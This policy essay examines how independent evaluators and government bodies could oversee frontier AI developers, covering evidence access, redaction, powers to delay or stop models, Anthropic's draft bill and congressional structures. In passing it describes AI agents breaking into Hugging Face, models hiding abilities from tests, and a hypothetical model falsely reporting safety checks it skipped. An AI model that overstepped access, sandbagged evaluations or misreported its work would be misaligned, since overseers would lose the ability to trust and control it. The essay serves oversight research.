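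A bad finding is therefore much more informative than a good one, because a single well-documented break-in can prove that a model sometimes exceeds its limits, while no practical number of clean tests can rule that out.

### "Insufficient evidence" as a finding

If an evaluator can only pass or fail a model, a developer may benefit from withholding records, because the evaluator can't point to a fault it hasn't seen and will be under pressure to pass the model. Kalkar and colleagues would prevent this by making "insufficient evidence" a valid result and requiring reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess.

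Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence can already qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and investors usually treat this as a serious warning. Brundage and colleagues cite the auditing standards on this in support of a stronger rule, under which auditors would draw adverse inferences if a company refused access without adequate justification. The standards are milder, since declining to give an opinion is different from concluding that the accounts are false. The milder response seems right when a record never existed or the developer has a good reason to withhold it, but an unexplained refusal justifies more suspicion.

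METR has already published a finding close to "insufficient evidence". In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. METR could reach that conclusion without showing that the risk was high. METR (2026) later published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and recommended that readers start with the original. Publishing both versions let readers see what METR thought before the company made any changes.

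Evaluators may overuse the option of answering "insufficient evidence." Nobody can prove that a model is aligned, so a cautious evaluator could give that answer every time and never be wrong. Regulators would learn nothing from this, and developers would have little reason to cooperate. To prevent this, evaluators could answer narrower questions, such as whether the developer's monitors caught most of the violations planted in a trial. They should also have to name the evidence that would change their answer.

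Outsiders who cannot judge a model's alignment should report whether the developer withheld evidence or no reliable method exists. A developer that withheld evidence can fix the problem by opening its files. If there is no reliable method, more access may not help, and treating the developer as uncooperative would be unfair. Officials would then have to decide what to do with a model that nobody can assess.

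### Trade secrets and espionage

Developers have good reason to worry that an evaluator in their offices might learn how they train their models and then go to work for a competitor. But the precautions they propose could make evaluation harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes talks about having laboratory employees watch embedded evaluators as they work, and about barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

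An employee who watched the evaluators would learn which records interested them, and other staff might be reluctant to speak frankly. Brundage and colleagues instead want the company to be unable to observe or influence the tests, so that it can't train its models to pass them. A limit on working for two laboratories at once would be reasonable for individuals. But if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody could compare the two companies from the inside.

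Some precautions protect both developers and evaluators. Companies planning a merger often give their most sensitive records to a small "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where they could exploit the information. An AI developer could do the same and have evaluators read the records on site, on secure devices that the developer can't use to spy on them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. So far they have used it only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

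An overseer would also be an attractive target for spies, because it would hold secrets from every major developer. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the SEC, the US securities regulator, and stole companies' unpublished results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. An AI overseer's files might describe weaknesses in a developer's monitoring, which would help an attacker and might help a later model that encountered them in its training data. The overseer should therefore do most of its work at the developer's site and never keep its own copy of a model's weights.

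Some evaluators may need security clearances, especially if they test for weapons risks or help verify an international agreement. Clearances can take many months, and the United States generally grants them only to citizens, which would exclude many AI researchers. Clearances also give the government power over private evaluators. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Christopher Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, and ordered the suspension of clearances at SentinelOne, where Krebs worked. A president who could not dismiss an SRO's board might still remove its staff from an investigation by revoking their clearances. Alignment work should therefore stay unclassified where possible, with a small cleared team for the parts that depend on government secrets.

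### What the public gets to read

Secrecy during an evaluation is easier to justify than secrecy about its results. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions of the findings.

| Reader | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| The developer and the body that licenses evaluators | The full report and its evidence |
| A regulator or court, if the developer must correct something | The same, under the same security rules |
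| Arbiters of a dispute | The parts relevant to the dispute |
| A business that uses the model | Findings about the model in that business's setting, without trade secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous results combined from many evaluations |
| The public | A statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limits |

The public version contains rather little information for a frontier developer, whose mistakes could affect people who never use its products. Other researchers could not check the reasoning behind the overall result. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including supporting evidence and any recommendations the developer had yet to address. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would say whether the removals affected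 its conclusions. These reports, combined with confidential versions for officials, seem a better minimum for alignment.

METR has already worked this way with Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed METR its unredacted report, and METR commented publicly on what the company had removed from the public version.

The hardest cases are those where a trade secret is also evidence of danger. For example, a commercially valuable training method might also be the reason a model learned to deceive. In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the later talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication. When Anthropic gave METR's team access in October,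 it kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI had even broader rights over METR's report on the break-in. It could redact anything not already public except the scope and terms of the investigation, and it limited direct quotations from its models' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is reassuring, but it depends on METR's willingness to object. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had affected its judgment calls on drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions.

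An independent arbiter would relieve evaluators of some of this pressure. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a developer that objected to a request for evidence would propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision if the two sides could not agree. A panel of other evaluators would review disputes over the findings. The developer could release the model before either process ended. A sensible default would let the evaluator publish on schedule without the disputed passage and explain how the omission affects its conclusions.

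Governments also keep parts of their oversight secret. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish its voluntary framework for testing AI models. Officials may have good reason to conceal how they test a model for weapons risks, but they seem to have much less reason to conceal which models they can examine, for how long, and who receives the results.

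## What powers an oversight body should hold

An evaluator who finds a serious fault in a model may only be able to describe it, and proposals differ widely on what should happen next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would let the government prevent a model from being trained. One of the bodies that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose could only publish its judgment of companies' answers to three questions about control.

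### From publishing to stopping

The table ranks seven powers by how much an overseer could make a developer do. Most proposals include little detail about the evidence each power requires, so the last column gives a suggested standard of evidence.

| Power | Who proposes it | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Publish findings | Rosenbacke and colleagues; Anthropic and OpenAI, for embedded evaluators | Any completed evaluation, including an inconclusive one |
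| Recommend changes | OpenAI, for CAISI | A clearly described fault and a plausible remedy |
| Require a reply | Yoshino and Lemos; the FRONTIER Act | A serious finding, with the records behind it |
| Order a correction | Thomas, for his industry body | A fault that a second team can reproduce, or a clear breach of the developer's own safety framework |
| Fine | Sunstein; the FRONTIER Act; the SAFE AI Act | Proof that the developer broke an existing rule |
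| Delay release | ARI; Thomas; Amodei | Credible evidence of a serious fault, or good reason to distrust the developer's safety tests |
| Stop training | Amodei; Sanders and Casar | Signs that a model is escaping control or tampering with its monitors, or dangerous abilities without matching safeguards |

An evaluator can publish a finding or ask the developer to reply before it is certain, because the developer can respond and readers can compare the two accounts. Ordering a correction should require more evidence, since the developer has to make the correction even if the finding turns out to be wrong.

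Fines are best kept for concealment and broken rules. If a company had to pay whenever an evaluator found a deceptive model, it would have a reason to look less hard for deception. Fines also need to be large enough to deter violations. Under the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, a developer that refused an evaluator access for the two weeks before a release would owe at most $14 million, which a large company might pay to avoid a delay.

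After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several members of Congress moved directly to proposing the stronger powers. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add model containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

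Weaker powers seem to work best when the oversight body can also use stronger ones. A bank supervisor can ask a question, then issue a warning, then an order, and finally revoke the bank's licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a warning has little force if the bank knows that an order will never follow. The owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant ignored the nuclear industry's own inspectors until a government agency closed the plant.

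A supervisor also has to be willing to use its strongest powers. The Swiss regulator FINMA raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA used many of its powers during that time, but never the most severe ones.

### A body that can only publish

The body that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would ask each company who inside it can stop a system, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer would need a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. A company could also admit that it had never tested its stop. The body would publish which answers met this standard and update its judgments every six months.

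Testing whether a company can stop its agents is the most useful part of this proposal. A company that has never practised halting a large group of them may discover in an emergency that nobody knows how, or that the person with authority can't be reached. A drill would cost little and would reveal nothing to competitors about how the company trains its models.

However, a company could pass by naming an executive who would never stop anything. The body also wouldn't examine models, so it couldn't detect a deceptive one or act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have companies start by publishing their own answers. A second stage would add the body and an outside supervisor with the contractual power to halt very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and agents operating outside a test environment. The power to halt training and releases would take effect only after a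 set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign wouldn't fall behind. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they might benefit if companies adopted the idea.

### Amodei's November plan

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei published his outline on 30 November. Under it, government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test frontier models for dangers that include loss of control. The government could then block a release or an internal training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this arrangement as close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent.

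In September Amodei suggested two ways to slow frontier AI development: limiting the computing power that companies use to improve their models, or blocking models that reach dangerous abilities without adequate safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. But it depends much more on good tests, because officials can measure computing power fairly well, while a model that hides its abilities could be scored below a capability threshold.

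The plan would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh reports. Fourteen days would give outsiders time to repeat a few tests but not to complete anything like Apollo Research's four-month assessment at OpenAI.

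An important advantage of a fixed wait over the other strong powers is that no official has to prove that a model is dangerous. Its weakness is that the time can pass without anyone checking the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead propose that the company commit in advance to a list of reviews that must be complete before the next step. The two ideas would work well together, with a minimum wait, a required review and a deadline so that a slow reviewer couldn't hold up a company indefinitely.

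Amodei opposes a general pause and calls his plan an early outline. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. According to Parekh, the essay included no government role or means of enforcement.

### The trigger in Anthropic's draft bill

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had been circulating a much weaker proposal in Congress. The leaked draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) confirms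 that injuries count toward the 50, though the threshold is sometimes shortened to 50 deaths.

Under the draft bill described in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), outside evaluators would assess each company every 180 days. They would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Rijo notes that the 37-page text never names Anthropic, but a company spokesperson has confirmed the draft.

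The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft doesn't also tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. In Hashim's account, the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

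For alignment, the draft's requirement that harm be imminent is a bigger problem than its numbers. An evaluator who catches a model lying about its work usually can't say whom the lies will hurt, or when, so a judge applying the draft's test would probably have to let the model continue. The requirement is easier to meet when a model is caught helping to design a pathogen, because the evaluator can describe a particular disaster.

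Requiring a court order is reasonable for a 45-day suspension. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day, so going to court doesn't have to be slow. But Commerce would need a strong case at the start, when it would know least about the fault.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the text left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was a bad sign even as an opening offer. The November plan answers much of that criticism, but Congress has only an outline of the plan.

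### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw frontier models once. On 10 June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut down access to both.

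According to Techdirt, researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls this the first use of export controls directly on a model's weights. The letter concerned foreign access, but American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may be why Anthropic did not simply block users abroad.

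*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the withdrawal was justified. Researchers have found ways around the safeguards of nearly every major model, so if a bypass were enough to justify removing a model, most of them would have to be removed. Officials may have had a stronger reason in this case, but no published standard required them to give it.

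The episode shows that a government can act very quickly without a set procedure, but Anthropic had no published test to pass and no date on which the order would lapse. It also had little chance of an appeal, because Congress has exempted decisions under the main export control law from the usual court review of agency actions. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the withdrawal as further evidence that the country needs a more stable regulatory system.

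This was one case, and it concerned misuse rather than alignment, but it seems to have shaped what Anthropic asked for afterwards. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the October draft to protect itself from a capricious executive, and in November Amodei asked for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. A bad use of an unregulated power can therefore lead to laws that make good uses of it too difficult.

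### Two weeks before a release

Suppose that 14 days before a new model's release, an evaluator gives it 400 coding tasks. In 12 of them, the model tells its developers that it ran safety checks it had skipped, and its written reasoning shows that it knew this was false. The developer replies that the failure is rare and harmless to customers. Nobody expects deaths in the next two weeks. But the developer used the same model to run some of its own safety tests, so those results may be unreliable.

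The table assumes that each arrangement is fully in force and covers this developer.

| Arrangement | Who learns of the finding | Who can act | How fast | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | The commission, if its rules require a report | The commission, by emergency order | Perhaps within days | A federal court |
| Thomas's industry body | The body's staff, then its government supervisor | The body can withhold approval and order more tests; the supervisor can suspend the model | At once, since release needs approval | If it follows FINRA, the body, then the supervisor, then a court |
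| FRONTIER Act, July | The developer and the Under Secretary | The developer; the commerce secretary if the risk is imminent and catastrophic | The developer's answer could come a week after release | Presumably a federal court, if the secretary suspends the model |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | The same people, from an evaluator the government chose | The same, as far as the summary shows | The same, unless the full text changes the deadlines | Presumably a federal court |
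| September accord | The developer's safety team, its auditor and a board committee | The developer | The same day, or never | Nobody outside the company |

Sunstein's commission could issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic" threats, so it could argue that a deceptive model is a catastrophic threat even if no disaster is imminent. Three of its five members would presumably have to agree. The developer could challenge an order in court, but the evaluator could not appeal a decision not to issue one. The president could also dismiss members who had voted against a favoured company.

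Thomas's industry body would handle this case best. The model could not be released until it passed, so the body would not need emergency powers or proof that anyone was in danger. The developer would have to show that it had fixed the fault or that the fault didn't matter. Models would also need the body's approval for internal use, which matters here because the model is already helping to test itself. The risk is that the body's rules might not cover this kind of deception, because developers helped write them.

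The next table shows how the case would proceed under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, assuming the Act's usual deadlines apply to a problem found between regular assessments.

| Day | What happens under the July bill, if everyone uses the full time |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator finds the deception |
| 7 | The evaluator reports it to the developer and the Under Secretary |
| 14 | The developer releases the model |
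| 21 | The developer's answer is due |
| 28 | The evaluator says whether the answer is adequate |
| 37 | The developer must have published a summary and redacted report |

People could therefore be using the model for more than three weeks before they read about the deception. The commerce secretary could suspend the model sooner only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which this finding probably doesn't show. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but the developer could release the model during it.

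November's revision would improve the finding more than the response to it. A government-assigned evaluator would have less reason to call the lies a minor bug, and guaranteed access would make it easier to see which of the developer's tests the model had run. Congress could fix the timing by barring release until the developer answered any serious finding. In this case, if the evaluator accepted the answer, the release would slip by at most two weeks, from day 14 to day 28. If the evaluator rejected it, an official should have to decide whether to extend the delay, and that decision should be open to a quick appeal in court.

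The accord would leave the response to the company. A careful board committee might stop the release within hours, faster than any government could, but a less careful one might accept the chief executive's view that the problem was minor. The auditor's contract would determine whether the public heard about it. The developer might tell officials, because the federal task force has warned companies against delayed notification, but the accord gives officials no power over the release.

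### Wrongful stops and missed ones

A stop can be wrongful because the fault was harmless, or because the official wanted to punish the company. A missed stop leaves a dangerous model in use. As a rough guide, a stop is worth ordering when

p × H > c × d,

where p is the chance that the stop prevents a disaster, H is the damage the disaster would do, c is the cost of each day's delay and d is the number of days.

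A developer that had to leave 100,000 chips idle, each of which would rent for $3 an hour, would lose $7.2 million a day. The table uses three periods from the proposals: ARI's 72-hour emergency order, the first suspension in Anthropic's draft, and the longest wait in Amodei's plan.

| Length of stop | Cost | Chance needed if the disaster would cost $1 billion | Chance needed if it would cost $10 billion |
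|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $22 million | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 45 days | $324 million | 32% | 3.2% |
| 90 days | $648 million | 65% | 6.5% |

These costs leave out lost sales and the model's value to its users, and the developer might find other work for its chips. The estimates of p would also be little better than guesses. Comparing rows is more reliable than using any single figure, and the comparison suggests that officials should be able to order a short stop on fairly weak evidence but should need much stronger evidence to extend it. A short stop is useful only if someone investigates during it, so a request for an extension should include what the investigators have learned.

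This reasoning also means that most short stops could be justified even though they turn out to be unnecessary. If officials acted on a 2.2 per cent chance of a billion-dollar disaster, about 98 of every 100 stops would prevent nothing. The companies would publicise those 98, and Congress might take the power away before the other two cases came up. A body that used the power often would need to explain in advance that most stops would prevent nothing, and keep each one very short.

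Some mistakes are also easier to reverse than others. If an oversight body fails to stop the release of a dangerous model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may still be able to withdraw it a week later. Developers can't withdraw open weights, so delaying release is much more valuable for open-weight models. If the body wrongly halts a training run, the developer loses time and money but can usually resume from a saved copy, so the work is rarely destroyed.

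Some officials will be too cautious, as critics of nuclear regulation argue, but officials overseeing a favoured industry may be too lenient. A company that is wrongly stopped will complain, while a failure to intervene when needed may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the overseer record its decisions not to act and that someone review them. In the hypothetical case, an official who let the release go ahead would have to explain in writing why 12 lies in 400 tasks were acceptable.

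## How oversight bodies answer to legislatures and the public

An overseer that presidents and companies can't influence is also hard for voters to influence. If an independent board clears a dangerous model, or holds up a harmless one for a year, elected officials may have no quick way to correct the decision. But if officials can overrule the board, they can reverse its good decisions as well as its bad ones. This conflict between independence and accountability is smaller if one institution decides what AI systems should be aligned to and another checks whether they are.

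### Who decides and who checks

Suppose a parent asks a model to help read a sixteen-year-old's private messages. An evaluator can measure how often the model helps, and psychologists can estimate how monitoring affects teenagers. People who accept both findings may still disagree about what the model should do, because some care more about a parent's authority and others about a teenager's privacy. Expertise can't settle that disagreement, so the company will decide for voters unless they and their representatives do.

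Whether a model deceived its testers is a question of fact, and an election cannot change the answer. The people who investigate such questions therefore have a much stronger claim to protection from political pressure than the people who set the targets.

An AI law could set the limits on models' behaviour and leave the testing to a protected body. Central banks already work under a similar division. In 1994, the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished between a central bank's freedom to choose its goals and its freedom to choose how to reach them. Congress gave the Federal Reserve its goals in 1977, including stable prices and maximum employment, and the Federal Reserve decides what interest rate will best achieve them.

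A vague legal target would leave the choice of values to the testers. If a law banned "serious deception", for example, an evaluator would have to decide whether 12 false reports in 400 tasks was serious. A limit of one false report in 10,000 tasks would require the evaluator only to measure the rate, though it would take about 30,000 tests without a false report to be fairly confident that a model complied.

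Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers, rather than private verifiers, decide which risks deserve regulation. Lawmakers would set the criteria, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be and how vulnerable the affected people are, and verifiers would apply them. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves that decision to the verifier, by having it weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk.

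For now, developers make most of these choices themselves. OpenAI's blueprint also proposes what the law should count as a safety risk. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint's definition covers catastrophes but not privacy, discrimination, fraud or lost jobs. The institute considers this choice defensible but convenient for developers, and warns that lawmakers are not really governing if they merely ratify companies' proposals.

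Elected officials can choose badly too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. Many Americans would not call that neutral. A law dictating which opinions private models express would probably also violate the First Amendment. Legislatures have a stronger case for limits that people with different politics can accept, such as a ban on models that deceive their overseers.

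### How a legislature controls an overseer

Congress controls an overseer first through the statute that creates it, which lists what the body may examine and order. A court can strike down anything beyond that list. A narrow list gives legislators more control but becomes outdated sooner. The Senate can also question and reject the nominee to lead the body, although after *Trump v. Slaughter* it can't stop the president from dismissing a leader it has confirmed.

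If an overseer depends on annual appropriations, Congress can use its budget each year to punish it for reckless decisions. Companies can also lobby Congress to punish the overseer when its decisions are correct. The Federal Reserve funds itself from its own income, and its chair must testify to Congress twice a year. Independent funding and regular testimony seem right for an AI examiner, because its findings will often annoy companies with large lobbying budgets.

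Legislators can base questions on an overseer's public reports. Committee staff can compare the reports with what developers have said, and the committee can then call witnesses to testify under oath and subpoena records if the witnesses refuse to provide them. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that Democrats plan once they control both chambers on 3 January 2027. One concerns the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and would supervise the verifiers under the FRONTIER Act.

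Hearings do less for accountability when the public can't watch them. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises Senator Chuck Schumer for holding much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023. That work produced a 31-page roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on innovation but contained few explicit safeguards, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Open meetings might have produced the same document, since many senators wanted to promote the industry. Closed sessions are reasonable when witnesses discuss an unfixed security hole, but the committee should publish the rest of the transcript.

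Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can overturn an overseer's decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Legislators therefore depend on others to catch individual mistakes. An inspector general or the Government Accountability Office could repeat a sample of the overseer's assessments, and a court could hear appeals.

Courts also check how an agency makes its rules. Normally the agency must publish a proposed rule, take comments from anyone, and explain its final decision. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's blueprint leaves this process out. An agency that often revises its standards is open to influence from whichever company understands the technology best, and public comment gives others a chance to object.

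An expiry date on an overseer's authority forces legislators to reconsider it, but also lets them end it by doing nothing. The US federal programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 after one senator blocked an extension, and inspectors lost their authority over roughly 3,200 facilities. A safer clause would require a vote by a certain date and keep the overseer running until Congress decided.

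These tools work only if legislators want to use them. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, doubts that they do. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes him as saying that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours more regulation. This money supports different positions on regulation, which helps somewhat, but OpenAI and Anthropic would both be subject to the overseer that Congress designs.

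### Private bodies that use public power

FINRA, which regulates brokers, can end a person's career, but the Senate does not confirm its governors, Congress does not set its budget, and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it. It answers to elected officials mainly through the SEC. Congress requires the Government Accountability Office to review the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years.

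An SRO or licensed verifier for AI would have the same gap. The table suggests how a statute could fill it.

| Tool | What a statute could require of a private body |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Keep to listed subjects, and leave the choice of acceptable risk to Congress |
| Confirmation | A Senate vote on the head of the supervising agency, but not on the private board |
| Budget | A levy fixed by law, with published accounts |
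| Reports | An annual report to Congress and the supervisor at the same time, plus a duty to answer public requests for records |
| Hearings | Yearly testimony from the board's chair |
| Independent review | Government auditors can examine the private body as well as its supervisor |
| Expiry | If Congress ends the private body's powers, the supervisor takes over its work |
| Courts | Appeal to the supervisor, then to a federal court |

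If the Senate confirmed the private board's members, the board could become official enough to lose its protection from the president. To preserve that protection, Congress has to accept less control over who sits on the board.

### The dispute over how Congress should organise itself

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and disagree about who in Congress should handle AI. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes a debate among Senate Democrats about how to set limits quickly. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) estimated in a letter of 19 November that the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill. President Trump can also veto any bill that passes, so proposals that need no presidential signature have a practical advantage.

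| Proposal | Who supports it | Who must agree | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate select committee | Hickenlooper, Gallego, Luján | The Senate | Investigate; write bills only if the Senate allows it |
| House select committee | House Democrats, reportedly | The House | Investigate, with subpoena power |
| Joint committee | Van Hollen, Slotkin | Both chambers | Develop legislation; Slotkin also wants full oversight powers |
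| Commission | Baird | Both chambers and normally the president | Report and recommend |
| Revived Office of Technology Assessment | Van Hollen | Both chambers and normally the president, to fund it | Study technology for Congress |

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants a select committee to "complement" the existing ones and keep constant attention on AI. Two other Democrats, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Ruben Gallego of Arizona, had already asked for one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*; Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, which includes his letter). In the House, Democrats were preparing a select committee, according to a Politico report cited by IAPP.

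Hickenlooper addressed his letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who were competing to lead the Senate's Democrats. Van Hollen answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers, stronger oversight by existing committees, and a law requiring independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A spokesperson for Schumer said the senator had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs. Schumer won on 1 December, although 12 senators voted for Van Hollen (Lee, 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*). With Schumer as leader, the chairs seem likely to keep control for now.

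Existing committees have been making their own plans. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an AI framework in October that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In June the House Republican leader, Steve Scalise, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation, the Miami Herald reported. There is a fairly strong case that these committees could act faster than a select committee, because they already have staff and authority over the relevant agencies. A select committee that couldn't write bills would also have to send its ideas to them.

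AI affects every standing committee, as Van Hollen says, and if an overseer has to answer to all of them, none may hold it properly to account. The 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. A single committee with technical staff could follow an AI overseer's work from year to year.

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee on AI with "full power to pass laws" (Slotkin, 2026), though both chambers would still vote on its bills. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 with nine members from each chamber. The committee could write legislation, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it fully informed. It became expert and powerful, but it also promoted nuclear power enthusiastically, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee could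 become just as loyal to its industry, so its members should probably rotate.

*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, supports a joint committee because of the danger from AI that automates AI research. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, a senior fellow at the same think tank, proposes a commission that would include legislators, former officials, outside experts and AI developers. The commission would ask what government should do, what developers and deployers should be accountable for, how they should share information, and which alliances are urgent.

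Baird wants a commission to issue its first report within six months, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent, though it took about 20 months. In October she hoped the work would prepare Congress to act by spring, but if Congress created the commission in January, the first report would be due in July. She would require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews without waiting for the report, which is sensible because a commission could otherwise become a reason to delay.

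The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress from 1972 to 1995. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it. Its staff of about 140 produced roughly 750 studies. Republicans stopped funding it in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year, arguing that other bodies could do the work. Critics also complained that its studies often took too long. The Government Accountability Office now does some similar work, but Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so reviving it would mainly require funding.

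A revived Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would be especially useful for alignment because legislators could ask its staff whether an overseer's tests were any good, rather than depend on the overseer, the White House or the developers for an answer. The old office couldn't compel companies to hand over records, so a new one would need a committee to subpoena them or Congress to change the law.

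Newsweek reports that two Democrats and a Republican in the House are launching a smaller group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can build support for bills but can't subpoena anyone.

### Which electorate sets the floor

Preemption determines whether state voters can demand more than Congress does. Suppose federal law requires an audit every year and California wants one every six months. California can add its rule if the federal law sets only a minimum, but not if it also sets a maximum.

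The Great American AI Act, the draft behind the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, but would still have let them regulate how people sell and use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the sponsors thought standards for audits and whistleblowers belonged at the federal level, with state attorneys general helping to enforce them. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn the existing floor "into a federal ceiling".

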